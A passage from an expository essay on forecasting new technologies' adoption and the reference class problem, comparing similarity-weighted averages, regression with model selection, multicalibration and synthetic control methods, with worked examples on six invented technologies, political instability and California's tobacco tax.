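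distance = √(w₁ × (difference in cost)² + w₂ × (difference in breadth)²).

An attribute with a weight of zero has no effect on similarity. Raising all the weights together makes every case more distant, which has the same effect as narrowing the bandwidth. The procedure that sets the weights therefore also sets the bandwidth.

The forecaster estimates the attribute weights with a form of leave-one-out cross-validation. She picks trial weights, removes one past case, and forecasts its outcome from the others. She squares the difference between the forecast and the actual outcome, repeats this for every other case, and adds up the squared errors. She then tries other weights and keeps the set with the smallest total. Gilboa and colleagues stress that a statistician can do this without a physician, because nobody has to judge which attributes matter medically.

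For the six technologies, the total squared error is 2.16 when both attributes are ignored, 1.93 with breadth alone at a weight of 1, 1.19 with cost and breadth at a weight of 1 each, and 1.01 with cost alone. Of these four settings, the procedure would choose cost alone and drop breadth. But this result depends on one technology, D, which was broad and still took more than 20 years. Without D's error, the total would be lower for equal weights (0.35) than for cost alone (0.52).

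First-order induction uses similar cases to predict an outcome. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) use the term second-order induction for learning from past cases which similarities matter. In their example, a child judges cars by their colour, while an adult has learned that the make is a better guide to quality.

A single case can change both the estimated frequency of success and the similarity weights. *Learning What is Similar* gives the example of a revolution in Poland that follows two failed attempts elsewhere in the Soviet bloc. Poland's success raises the overall frequency from 0 in 2 to 1 in 3, which is still discouraging for the next country. But only Poland's attempt came after glasnost, the Soviet policy of openness. Anyone who learns weights from these cases would now treat timing as important, and the relevant frequency would become 1 in 1, counting only attempts after glasnost.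 People in Eastern Europe may well have reasoned this way, and they turned out to be right. The same reasoning would have given equal importance to any other attribute that happened to set Poland apart.

Argenziano and Gilboa work out when past cases are enough to determine the weights. If there are many cases and few attributes, and the outcome depends on those attributes in a regular way, the procedure will very probably identify the attributes that matter, and different forecasters will then make similar predictions. People agree about when water boils because they can repeat the experiment as often as they like and only a few conditions, such as temperature and air pressure, are relevant. Historians of revolutions have few cases and can always suggest another military, economic or social attribute. With many attributes and few cases, several different sets of attributes will usually explain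 the past cases about equally well. Finding the best set is also computationally hard. No known method is guaranteed to do it quickly as attributes are added, and 20 attributes already give more than a million sets.

Gilboa and his co-authors call a probability objective if most reasonable people would agree on it. But two reasonable people could apply the same procedure to the same short record and end up with different attributes. This weakens the claim to objectivity where a forecaster of new technologies would most like to rely on it.

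### How learning the weights breaks the axiom

Estimating the weights also undermines the argument from the two doctors. The combination axiom leads to the formula only if each patient's weight stays the same when other patients are added to the record, but a doctor who estimates the weights will change them as the record grows.

An invented case shows how pooling records can reverse a conclusion. Mary has a heart condition and consults two doctors. Each has operated on five patients with the condition, of whom two did well, and five without it, who all did well. With so few patients, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six, so each doctor ignores the condition and tells Mary that 7 in 10 operations succeed. When they pool their records, 4 of 10 patients with the condition did well, compared with 10 of 10 without it. A gap this large would arise by chance only about one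 time in 90, so the doctors now give the condition a heavy weight and tell Mary that her chance is 40%. The pooled record no longer supports the operation, although each doctor's own record did.

Gilboa and colleagues admit that someone who follows their advice on estimating weights will violate the axiom, and can no longer be sure that the formula makes sense. They suggest updating the weights only occasionally, so that the axiom holds between updates, but call this solution rather awkward. Argenziano and Gilboa similarly argue that the axiom holds approximately because people make predictions continually but rarely revise their sense of what is similar.

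That is a fair answer for a hospital that forecasts hundreds of operations between revisions. It helps much less with a single new technology, because the forecaster estimates the weights and makes the forecast at the same time, from the same record. She would do better to defend the formula as kernel regression, which needs similar cases to have similar prospects, and enough of them near the target, but no combination axiom. She can also check its errors on past cases. For example, *A Similarity-Based Approach for Macroeconomic Forecasting* (Dendramis, Kapetanios and Marcellino, 2020) reports good results for American economic indicators, particularly during crises.

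### Operations and wars

Gilboa and his co-authors do not think the formula suits every question, even with good weights. They contrast Mary with George, an investor who wants to know the chance of another war in the Middle East within a year. Part of his difficulty is deciding what counts as a case. He could treat each year as one, but some wars last longer than a year and some years contain more than one war. Dividing the record differently changes the frequency. He must also decide whether to include wars from biblical times.

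Similarity weights can help George by giving ancient wars little weight, but they don't account for the effect of earlier wars on later ones. Governments and armies learn from the last war, and they may have achieved its aims or still be pursuing them. A war therefore changes the likelihood of the next one as well as providing evidence about it. Mary can reasonably assume that another patient's operation has no effect on hers, although Gilboa and colleagues mention a possible exception in which her surgeon has just failed in another operation and faces a lawsuit.

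They conclude that the formula does not require identical cases but does require causally independent ones. It gives what they consider an objective probability for Mary's operation, but they know of no method that would give one for George's war. They also exclude situations in which people use the data to form a general theory and then predict from it, and they acknowledge that a weighted average cannot follow a trend beyond the range of recorded outcomes.

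Past technologies fall somewhere between operations and wars in how separate the cases are. Firms took up the internet quickly partly because they already had computers, so the two are not independent cases. It is also unclear whether the internet, email and online shopping are one case or three. But technologies further apart in time and use, such as the steam engine and the photocopier, are less dependent on each other. A forecaster can reduce the problem by treating closely connected technologies as a single case, though this leaves fewer cases.

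### The shortage of neighbours

Similarity weighting needs some past cases close to the target, and such cases quickly become rare as the number of attributes grows. For example, in 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily records for pairs of days on which the atmosphere over the Northern Hemisphere looked alike. He described each state by the heights of three pressure levels at about 1,000 points. Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021), in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances*, quote his conclusion that there were "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones".

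In 1994, the meteorologist Huug van den Dool estimated how long a record Lorenz would have needed. It would take about 10³⁰ years for two observed flow patterns over the hemisphere to match within measurement error, according to *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case* (2014). The Earth is less than 10¹⁰ years old, so nobody could collect a long enough record even with a far looser standard for a match.

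The share of past cases that closely match a target shrinks quickly as attributes are added. Suppose each attribute runs from 0 to 10, past cases are spread evenly over that range, and the attributes are unrelated to each other. A past case counts as near if it is within 1 point of the target on every attribute. If the target is at least 1 point from either end of each scale, a fifth of past cases are near when there is one attribute, and 1 in 25 when there are two. Each further attribute removes four fifths of the remaining cases.

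| Number of attributes | Share of cases that are near | Near cases expected among 100 | Cases needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 | 14 |
| 2 | 4% | 4 | 74 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.8 | about 370 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.03 | about 9,400 |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.00001 | about 29 million |

The last column follows van den Dool's reasoning, as Platzer and colleagues set it out. If a is the share of cases that are near on one attribute and d is the number of attributes, the record must hold about 3/aᵈ cases, at least when near cases are rare, so the required record grows exponentially with the number of attributes. *The prediction of future from the past* reaches a similar limit through Kac's lemma. On average, the wait until a system returns to a given region is one divided by the share of time it spends there. With ten unrelated attributes, that share is tiny, so the average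 wait is very long.

When many attributes matter, the nearest cases are also not much closer than the rest. Platzer and colleagues show that in a long record the distance to the k-th nearest case grows roughly as k^(1/d), where d is the number of attributes. With two attributes, the 32nd nearest case is about four times as far away as the second nearest, but with ten it is only about 32% farther. The forecaster can still rank the cases by distance, but the ranking no longer separates a few close cases from many distant ones. Widening the bandwidth to include enough cases moves her estimate back toward the overall base rate.

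Real attributes are usually related, which makes the shortage less severe. In the invented example, cheap technologies tend to be broad. The correlation between cost and breadth is −0.87, so the two attributes together describe little more than one independent property. The severity of the shortage depends on the number of attributes that vary independently among the actual cases, which can be much smaller than the number of columns in the table.

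Forecasters can also use fewer attributes. According to Platzer and colleagues, meteorologists now usually reduce the number of dimensions as far as they can before searching for similar states, then average over a few tens of those states. With larger archives of observations and simulated weather, this often yields good matches.

But using fewer attributes doesn't guarantee that the most similar cases will behave alike. In September 2014, many forecasters expected an El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that affects weather around the world. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case* compared that year with the years from 1950 to 2013, using only the sea surface temperature in one region over the previous 13 months, with more weight on recent months. Three of the six most similar years led to an El Niño that winter. By January, temperatures in the six ranged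 from 0.3°C below normal to 1.4°C above. The article gives two reasons: the record holds only about 60 well-observed years, so even the best matches were not very close, and any set of criteria leaves out some relevant information. In a fluid such as the ocean or the atmosphere, small differences between two cases can quickly become large.

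## The case for regression on case attributes

Unlike a similarity-weighted average, regression does not need past cases near the target, as long as the outcome changes with the attributes in a regular way. The forecaster uses the whole record to estimate how the outcome rises or falls with each attribute, then applies those estimates to the target. For example, an expensive technology with one narrow use is a poor match for a cheap one with many uses, but it still helps the forecaster estimate the effect of cost.

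Some of the most direct arguments for regression as an answer to the reference class problem come from people writing about court cases. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. To make her background risk look low, she compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The defendant points out that she smokes, which puts her in a class with a higher background risk. Both classes are sensible, so common sense gives the jury little help in choosing between them. It would rule out a class based on handbag colour and a taste for sushi, but no competent lawyer would propose one.

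Cheng argues that choosing a reference class and choosing a statistical model are the same problem, and that statisticians already have good methods for choosing models.

### A class as a small regression

A linear regression forecasts with an equation:

forecast = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The x's are the target's values on k attributes. The b's, called coefficients, are the same for every case. The usual way to set them is least squares, which finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared errors on the past cases.

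A reference class is the simplest version of this equation. It has one attribute, which is 1 for cases in the class and 0 for all others. Suppose x is 1 for technologies with a breadth of 6 or more. For the six invented technologies, least squares gives

share reaching half of firms within 20 years = 1/3 + 1/3 × x.

The forecast is 67% for a broad technology and 33% for any other, which are just the frequencies in the two classes.

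The equation becomes more useful when classes overlap. With one yes-or-no attribute for cheap (a cost of 5 or less) and another for broad, least squares gives

years = 36.2 − 13.5 × cheap − 11.5 × broad.

The regression forecasts 11.2 years for a technology that is both cheap and broad. Venn would have averaged only the technologies with both attributes, A and B, which gives 12.5 years. The regression uses all six technologies, but only by assuming that being cheap shortens the forecast by the same 13.5 years whether or not a technology is broad. We can drop that assumption by adding a third attribute, which is 1 only for technologies that are both cheap and broad, but the forecast then returns to 12.5 years and again depends on only two cases.

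A straight line is awkward for yes-or-no outcomes, because it can give probabilities below 0% or above 100%. Forecasters therefore usually use the logistic form:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

The predicted probability always lies between 0 and 1. Each extra point on an attribute multiplies the odds (the chance of yes divided by the chance of no) by a fixed factor, e raised to the power of that attribute's coefficient.

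Assuming a fixed factor makes it possible to estimate a probability for a combination of attributes that has no data. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, quotes an old puzzle about Jones, a Texan philosopher. 99% of Texans are millionaires, 1% of philosophers are, and nobody has figures for Texan philosophers. Franklin calls the problem unsolved. But suppose 5% of all people are millionaires, and being a Texan raises the odds by the same factor among philosophers as among people in general. The odds are 1 to 19 for everyone and 99 to 1 for Texans, so the factor is 1,881. Philosophers start at 1 to 99, so Texan philosophers have odds of 19 to 1, or a 95% chance of being millionaires. If half of all people were millionaires, the same reasoning would give 50%. Both estimates depend on the fixed-factor assumption and use no data on Texan philosophers.

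### Choosing attributes in court

Cheng compares choosing a reference class to fitting a curve to data on students' grades and study hours. A straight line may miss a real bend in the data. A very flexible curve can pass close to every point, but it then fits the noise in this group of students and predicts the next group badly, which statisticians call overfitting. A class that is too narrow overfits in the same way, because it takes in too many attributes and too much noise, while a class that is too broad ignores useful information.

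Statisticians balance the two with formulas such as the Akaike Information Criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2 × (number of fitted quantities) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

The likelihood is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the observed outcomes. Lower scores are better, so an extra attribute is worth including only if it raises the logarithm of the likelihood by more than one. If two lawyers proposed rival classes, each class could be scored, and the judge would use the one with the lower score.

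Franklin prefers a more direct test, in which an attribute is relevant if it is correlated with the outcome, as the number of bathrooms is with the price of a house. A relevant attribute can still be redundant if other attributes carry the same information. The ideal class consists of the cases that share all the relevant attributes with the target. For the smuggler Charles Shonubi, that class would be Nigerian couriers at Kennedy airport in the same period. Nobody has reason to think his job as a toll collector affected the size of his loads, so it isn't part of the definition.

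The rule is clear, but a correlation can only be found for an attribute that varies in the data. Records of 117 Nigerian smugglers at one airport can't show whether nationality or the airport made any difference. Franklin allows people to rely on general knowledge in such cases if others can challenge it, for example by cross-examination.

Cheng set out to answer an objection from Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, who argued in 2007 that the choice of class is ultimately a matter of argument and judgement. Cheng concedes that, if they are right, statistical models have not done much for the law of evidence. Nance (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference*, agreed that the problem is everywhere but denied that researchers who use probability had ever assumed they could pick a single correct class without judgement. In a reply to Nance and others, Pardo and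 Allen (2017) discuss the limits of probabilistic models and how these relate to explanation-based accounts of legal proof.

Mark Colyvan and Helen Regan went furthest, claiming that no principled method can establish that a class is relevant. Franklin, in *The Objective Bayesian Conceptualisation of Proof and Reference Class Problems*, finds this hard to believe. People and animals stay alive by judging risks from frequencies, such as the risk of a lion behind a rock, and to do so they must be able to tell relevant classes from irrelevant ones. He is right about risks that animals face every day, but it is less clear that the same skill extends to events that happen a few times a century.

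Cheng admits that nobody knows how to find the single best model of anything. But he argues that a court only has to decide which side's class is better, and can use AIC to compare them. This works well when two opposing lawyers each have a reason to expose the weakness of the other's class. A forecaster working alone has to propose all the candidates herself, and the best of them may still be poor.

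Franklin accepts AIC as a respectable choice but doubts the theory behind it. He says physicists have reason to expect simple laws, but nobody expects an economy to be simple. He thinks models with few attributes predict well only because they tend to be smooth, meaning their forecasts change little between similar cases. A forecaster can get smoothness directly from kernel regression, so the dispute between Cheng and Franklin is partly between regression and similarity weighting.

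### Fitting the six technologies

With cost and breadth on their full scales from 0 to 10, least squares gives

years = 14.95 + 3.03 × cost − 1.54 × breadth.

Each point of cost adds about three years to the forecast, and each point of breadth subtracts about a year and a half. For the target, with a cost of 3 and a breadth of 7, the forecast is 14.95 + 9.09 − 10.78, or 13.3 years, compared with 14.3 from similarity weighting.

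A least-squares forecast is also a weighted sum of the past outcomes, but unlike similarity weights, its weights can be negative. For this target they are 40% for A, 33% for B, 20% for C, 13% for D, zero for E and −7% for F. If F had taken 50 years instead of 40, the forecast for the target would have fallen by eight months, because a longer delay for the most expensive technology makes the line steeper and lowers it at the cheap end. Under similarity weighting, the same change would have raised the forecast slightly. E has no weight here but would have some for most other targets. The effective number of cases is 3.0, compared with 2.6 for similarity weighting.

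Regression also gives a range. If the relation is linear and the errors follow a normal distribution, there is a 95% chance that the new technology will take between 7 and 19.5 years, and a 98% chance that it will take less than 20. This calculation uses more of the record than a count of successes does, because it reflects that D missed the 20-year mark by only two years while F missed it by twenty.

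The forecaster has to decide whether to include breadth in the equation. The table gives the scores for four versions. The third column is the total from leave-one-out cross-validation, and the last is a version of AIC with an extra penalty for small samples. Lower is better in every column.

| Attributes used | Squared error on the six cases | Squared error when each case is left out | AIC | AIC corrected for small samples |
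|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 673 | 970 | 32.3 | 36.3 |
| Breadth | 94 | 174 | 22.5 | 34.5 |
| Cost | 24 | 48 | 14.4 | 26.4 |
| Cost and breadth | 9 | 33 | 10.1 | 50.1 |

Cross-validation and plain AIC favour the equation with both attributes. The corrected AIC favours the one with cost alone, and ranks the equation with both attributes below one with none, because it heavily penalises fitting four quantities (three coefficients and the spread of the errors) to six cases. So Cheng's judge could reach opposite verdicts depending on which criterion he used. Model selection still requires him to choose a criterion instead of a class, but this is an improvement because people can settle on a criterion before they know whose forecast it will favour.

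The disagreement does not matter for this target. The equation with cost alone also gives 13.3 years, because a breadth of 7 is exactly what we would expect from the record at a cost of 3. The disagreement would matter for a technology whose breadth was unusual for its cost. With a cost of 3 and a breadth of 2, the equation with cost alone still gives 13.3 years, while the equation with both attributes gives 21.

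The straight line is also an assumption, and for a technology with no cost and a breadth of 10 it gives a forecast slightly below zero years. Fitting the logarithm of the years instead rules out negative forecasts and again gives 13.3 years for our target. The forecast for a target in the middle of the record depends little on the assumed shape.

### When one attribute separates the outcomes

Logistic regression has no solution on these six cases, though it might seem to suit the question of whether half of firms will use the technology within 20 years. It has no solution because cost separates the outcomes perfectly. The technologies that reached half of firms in time have costs of 2, 3 and 5, and those that didn't have costs of 6, 8 and 9.

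A logistic curve in cost alone that passes through 50% at a cost of 5.5 shows the problem. With a slope of 1, it gives the six observed outcomes a joint probability of 31% and the target a 92% chance of success. The joint probability rises to 78% with a slope of 4 and to 99% with a slope of 10. Every steeper curve fits better, so no finite slope is best. Adding breadth doesn't help, since the software can always give breadth a coefficient of zero and keep making the cost curve steeper. In practice, the software either reports a failure or stops at a huge coefficient.

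As the slope grows, the curve turns into a step, with a probability of 100% below the boundary and 0% above it. This is the same as using the fixed class of cheap technologies, which was unattractive because it led to too much confidence in a few cases.

The usual remedy is a penalty on large coefficients. Instead of maximising the log-likelihood alone, the forecaster maximises

log-likelihood − (λ/2) × slope²,

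where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. Now a steeper curve has to earn its steepness. With λ = 0.1 the target's chance of success is 99.8%, with λ = 1 it is 92%, and with λ = 10 it is 71%. A very strong penalty flattens the curve and returns the forecast to the overall base rate of 50%. The penalty does much the same job as the bandwidth in similarity weighting, and it affects the forecast just as much. In Bayesian terms, it amounts to a prior belief that the slope is probably close to zero.

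Cross-validation gives some guidance on λ even here. If we leave out D, no remaining case has a cost between 5 and 8, and an almost unpenalised curve puts its step at 6.5. The curve would then predict with near certainty that D, with a cost of 6, succeeded, but D failed. This shows that some penalty is necessary, although six cases are too few to fix its size with any precision.

Perfect separation is common when cases are few. With six cases and five attributes, some combination of the attributes will almost always separate the successes from the failures, even if coin tosses decided the outcomes. So a perfect fit to a short record is no evidence that the attributes matter.

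### Forecasting political instability

Political scientists have used logistic regression on a much longer record. In 2010 Jack Goldstone and his co-authors, members of an academic group funded by the American government, published a model to predict which countries would become unstable within two years. They counted outbreaks of civil war, collapses of democratic government and genocides around the world from 1955 to 2003. Because such events are rare, they matched each one with three randomly chosen countries that were stable at the time, instead of using every country in every year. They then looked for attributes that distinguished the unstable country from the stable ones two years in advance.

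The published model needs only four attributes:

- the type of regime, in five categories from full autocracy to full democracy
- infant mortality, compared with the world average
- whether at least four neighbouring countries have armed conflicts
- whether the state discriminates against a minority.

The model classified more than 80% of the cases correctly. Regime type mattered most. Other things being equal, the odds of instability were more than thirty times higher in partial democracies with bitter factional politics than in full autocracies. A regression with a single scale from autocracy to democracy would have missed much of this, because the danger is greatest in the middle. The researchers found the pattern by turning the scale into five yes-or-no classes, so their model is partly a regression and partly a set of reference classes.

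The 80% figure is easy to misread because a quarter of the countries in the matched sample became unstable, a much larger share than in the world as a whole. Suppose instability begins in 2% of countries in a given period, and the model is right about 80% of both the stable and the unstable ones. Among 1,000 cases, it would correctly flag 16 of the 20 outbreaks but also flag 196 stable countries, so only about one warning in 13 would be followed by instability. That is still nearly four times the base rate, which is useful for deciding which countries to watch. But anyone who fits a model to a matched sample must adjust it to the true base rate before reading off probabilities.

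Goldstone and his co-authors also tested the model on the years 1995 to 2004, which they had not used to fit it, and most of the outbreaks occurred in the fifth of countries it ranked most at risk. In 2020 Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues tested it again with newer data. They found that its accuracy had varied a good deal over the decades, had peaked during the period of the original test, and had since declined. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, did not fully explain the decline. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time. Such change violates an assumption that regression shares with similarity weighting, that attributes keep the same relation to the outcome. A regression on a few dozen technologies spread over two centuries would be at least as vulnerable to this problem.

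### Equal weights

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that, with few cases, estimating the coefficients may do more harm than good. He instead put the attributes on a common scale, set the sign of each so that higher values predicted a better outcome, and added them up.

Equal weights predicted better than fitted ones in some of his comparisons, but not all. In predicting how professors would later rate graduate students outside the sample used for fitting, the regression's forecasts had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings, and the equally weighted sum had a correlation of 0.48. For students' grades, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.60. Regression did better at telling neurotic from psychotic patients, with a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.34 for the equally weighted sum.

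Equal weights can do well because fitted coefficients reflect chance features of the sample, and because very different coefficients can give similar forecasts when the attributes are correlated. Both are true of the six technologies. If we drop D and refit the equation, the saving from each point of breadth falls from 1.54 years to 0.36, but the forecast for the target only moves from 13.3 years to 13.7. With equal weights on cost and breadth, and a single slope to convert the sum into years, the forecast is 13.6. The record is therefore good enough to forecast this target, but far too short to estimate how much breadth matters.

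Dawes's method still depends on someone knowing which attributes to include and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. It gives an irrelevant attribute as much weight as a relevant one, whereas a regression with enough data would give the irrelevant attribute a coefficient near zero. Equal weights suit a forecaster who knows which attributes matter but has too few cases to estimate how much each one matters.

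### Neural networks and many classes at once

Some forecasters, at the other extreme, have millions of cases and thousands of attributes. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, discuss a claim that Buchholz made in 2023 about deep neural networks, which are very flexible models built from many layers of simple calculations. Buchholz argues that in some settings these networks avoid the trade-off ordinary regression faces between a narrow class and a reliable one. They can use a huge number of attributes, which makes the implied class very narrow, and still predict new cases well, even after fitting their training data perfectly. One explanation is that the usual training procedure tends towards simple solutions, which give irrelevant attributes little or no weight.

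The claim is limited to large data sets and to new cases that come from the same source as the old ones. Small changes to the input can also cause some networks to make errors. Roth and Tolbert reject the claim even for large data sets, because equally accurate networks often give different predictions for the same person. If one network puts a patient's risk at 10% and another puts it at 40%, the hospital again has to choose between two reference classes, but now nobody can identify the classes.

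Their own proposal builds on multicalibration, a method that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. The forecaster lists many overlapping classes, rather than choosing one, and requires a single model to be right on average in each. Suppose a hospital's model gives patients over 70 an average readmission risk of 20%, but 30% of them are readmitted. The hospital raises the forecast for each of these patients by 10 points. If they make up a quarter of all patients, the mean squared error falls by 0.25 × 0.1², or 0.0025. The hospital then checks the next class, such as patients with diabetes, and returns to the over-70s if a later correction makes their average wrong again. Each worthwhile correction lowers the error by at least a minimum amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so the process must end.

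Two models could both pass these checks and still disagree about many patients. Roth and Tolbert use the disagreement to define a new class. They take the patients to whom the first model gives a clearly higher risk than the second, and look at how many came back. The two average forecasts for this group are far apart, so at least one must be far from the observed rate, and correcting that model makes it more accurate. Roth and Tolbert do the same for patients to whom the second model gives the higher risk, and repeat until the models nearly agree.

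The method needs a lot of cases. Roth and Tolbert estimate that bringing two fairly good models within 5 percentage points of each other for 95% of people, with 95% confidence, takes about 800 rounds of correction and 34,000 cases. A hospital network or an insurer can find that many, but a historian of technology can't. The number of cases needed doesn't grow with the number of attributes, which is a great advantage over searching for near neighbours.

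The problem remains for a single individual, which Roth and Tolbert illustrate with a rodeo at which only 10 of the 1,000 people present had paid. Of the 10 former boy scouts there, 9 had paid, and so had 2 of the 3 Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The chance that he paid is 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on whether he is classed as an attendee, a former scout or a Canadian. In fact he must have paid, because otherwise the nine scouts and two Canadians who paid would be eleven different people, and only ten paid. Someone who knew only the three percentages could not have worked this out. Multicalibration would not have helped either, because it can check a model only against classes large enough to have a measurable rate.

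## The case for synthetic control and composite analogues

A synthetic control is a weighted average of several cases that resembles the target more closely than any one of them does. The economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate how much terrorism had cost the economy of the Basque Country, which they compared with a weighted average of two other Spanish regions. The cases that can be included in the average are called the donor pool.

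A later study estimated how rich West Germany would have been if it had not reunified with East Germany in 1990. Austria was the most similar of 16 industrialised countries, but it was a poor stand-in because its trade openness was 74.6, compared with 56.8 for West Germany, and its income per head was about $1,000 lower. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) describes a mixture of 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands, which had a trade openness of 56.9 and an income per head within $10 of West Germany's.

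The mixture works because its members differ from West Germany in opposite directions. The other four countries have an average trade openness of about 44, which offsets Austria's 74.6. Similarity weighting doesn't account for whether such differences cancel out.

### Choosing the weights

Suppose the target has the values x₁ to xₖ on k attributes, and donor j has the values x₁ⱼ to xₖⱼ. The method looks for the donor weights wⱼ that minimise

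√( v₁(x₁ − Σwⱼx₁ⱼ)² + … + vₖ(xₖ − Σwⱼxₖⱼ)² ),

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to one. Each bracket holds the gap between the target and the composite on one attribute, and the v's determine how much each gap counts. An analyst can set the v's by judgement, or choose the ones whose composite best follows the target's outcomes before the event. With a long enough record, she can build composites from the first part of that period and keep the v's that predict the second part best.

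The ban on negative weights keeps the composite within the range of the donors. A regression for West Germany gave negative weights to Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, and it matched West Germany's attributes perfectly. Regression does that even when no donor resembles the target, so the perfect match does not show that the donors are comparable. The synthetic control had an inflation rate of 3.5%, compared with 2.6% in West Germany, and readers of the study can see the discrepancy.

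Possible bias in a composite of five countries is also easy to discuss. Abadie points out that reunification may have diverted demand and investment away from neighbours such as Austria. If it did, the composite was too poor after 1990, and the study understates how much reunification reduced West Germany's income. That argument would be hard to make about a regression that spreads positive and negative weights over 16 countries.

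The attributes to be matched usually include earlier values of the outcome itself, which help with attributes that nobody recorded. Abadie and his co-authors justify this with a model:

outcome of case j in year t = δₜ + θₜZⱼ + λₜμⱼ + εⱼₜ

Here δₜ is a trend that all cases share, Zⱼ is the recorded attributes, μⱼ is the unrecorded ones, and εⱼₜ is a passing shock. The effects of the attributes, θₜ and λₜ, can change from year to year. Nobody can match μⱼ directly, but a composite that follows the target closely for many years probably has similar unrecorded attributes, because otherwise the passing shocks would have had to offset the difference year after year. Over three or four years that could happen by chance, and a larger donor pool makes it more likely. The bound that Abadie and his co-authors derive on the method's bias therefore shrinks as the matched history gets longer and rises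 with the number of donors.

### Cigarette sales in California

In November 1988, Californians passed Proposition 99, which raised the tax on cigarettes by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) estimated how many cigarettes Californians would have bought without Proposition 99. The rest of the country was a poor comparison, because cigarette sales had started to fall in California while still rising elsewhere.

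The researchers excluded from the donor pool four states that had introduced their own tobacco programmes, seven that had raised their cigarette taxes by at least 50 cents, and the District of Columbia. This left 38 states. They matched a weighted average of these states to California on income, cigarette prices, beer consumption, the share of young people, and cigarette sales in 1975, 1980 and 1988. The resulting composite was 33.4% Utah, 23.4% Nevada, 19.9% Montana, 16.4% Colorado and 6.9% Connecticut. The other 33 states had a weight of zero.

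| Before Proposition 99 | California | Composite | Average of the 38 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packs sold per person, 1975 | 127.1 | 127.0 | 132.8 |
| Packs sold per person, 1980 | 120.2 | 120.4 | 136.6 |
| Packs sold per person, 1988 | 90.1 | 91.6 | 114.2 |
| Price per pack (cents) | 89.4 | 89.4 | 87.3 |
| Beer per person (gallons) | 24.3 | 24.2 | 23.8 |
| Share aged 15–24 | 17.4% | 17.4% | 17.3% |

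The composite was noticeably poorer than California because income added little to the prediction once the other attributes were included. From 1970 to 1988, the composite's sales typically differed from California's by less than two packs per person a year.

After 1988, cigarette sales in California fell below those of the composite. From 1989 to 2000, Californians bought an average of almost 20 fewer packs per person each year, a reduction of about a quarter, and by 2000 the gap was 26 packs. An earlier regression study by Fichtenberg and Glantz estimated a reduction of about 14 packs by 1997, while the synthetic control estimate is 24. The donor pool probably explains part of the difference, because the regression compared California with the rest of the country, including Massachusetts and Florida, which had passed similar laws.

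Abadie and his co-authors then checked how often the method finds an effect where there is none. They ran 38 placebo tests, repeating the analysis each time as if a different donor state had passed the law. In some of these tests, the composite fit poorly even before 1988. New Hampshire, for example, had the highest sales per person in every year before 1988, so no average of other states could match it. To allow for this, they divided each state's mean squared gap after 1988 by its mean squared gap before. California's ratio was about 130, the highest of the 39 states. If the state for the law had been picked at random, the chance of picking the one with the highest ratio would be 1 in 39 (2.6%). California wasn't picked at random, so this figure shows how it ranks among the states but isn't a strict significance test.

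### When to trust a composite

Abadie warns against applying the method mechanically, and describes the conditions under which a composite is credible:

- The composite closely matches the target's attributes and follows its earlier outcomes for a long time. If no mixture of donors comes close, he advises against using the method at all.
- Each donor with a positive weight is itself reasonably similar to the target.
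- No donor went through the same kind of event, felt the effects of the target's event, or suffered a large shock of its own that would not have hit the target.
- People did not change their behaviour in anticipation of the event. If they did, the analyst can date the event earlier.
- The outcome is not so erratic that ordinary fluctuations could hide the effect, and the data continue for long enough after the event to show it.

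Some of these conditions conflict. Neighbouring countries go through the same economic shocks as the target, which makes them good donors, but they are also the most likely to feel the effects of the event. A longer history gives a better test of the match, but the further back it goes, the more likely the economy has changed since.

Abadie recommends two checks. The first is to pretend the event happened earlier. When researchers moved German reunification back to 1980 in the data, the composite still followed West German income closely until about 1990, when a gap appeared. The second is to remove the contributing donors one at a time. The estimated effect of reunification on income stayed negative whichever of the five countries was removed.

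### Mixing the six technologies

A mixture of 3/7 A, 3/7 B and 1/7 D matches the target technology's cost of 3 and breadth of 7 exactly:

cost = (3 × 2 + 3 × 3 + 1 × 6)/7 = 3

breadth = (3 × 8 + 3 × 6 + 1 × 7)/7 = 7

The same weights give a forecast of (3 × 10 + 3 × 15 + 1 × 22)/7, or 13.9 years until half of firms use the technology. That is between the 13.3 years from regression and the 14.3 from similarity weighting. Similarity weighting produces a composite with a cost of 3.0 but a breadth of only 6.7, so its forecast is for a slightly narrower technology.

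Other mixtures match the target just as well. The table shows four, and every other exact match is a blend of these four.

| Mixture | Forecast in years | Average squared distance of its members from the target | Effective number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 A, 1/3 C | 13.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 3/7 A, 3/7 B, 1/7 D | 13.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 5/7 A, 1/7 B, 1/7 E | 14.3 | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| 3/4 A, 1/8 B, 1/8 F | 14.4 | 9.3 | 1.7 |

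If two different mixtures both give the best match, so does any blend of them, so there are infinitely many best mixtures. Software may then return a mixture of distant cases even though a mixture of close ones matches just as well. This is rarely a problem for a single target with many attributes, because such a target usually lies outside the range of the donors, and a target outside that range normally has only one best mixture.

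Abadie and L’Hour (2021), in *A Penalized Synthetic Control Estimator for Disaggregated Data*, solve the problem by adding a penalty for distant donors. Their version minimises

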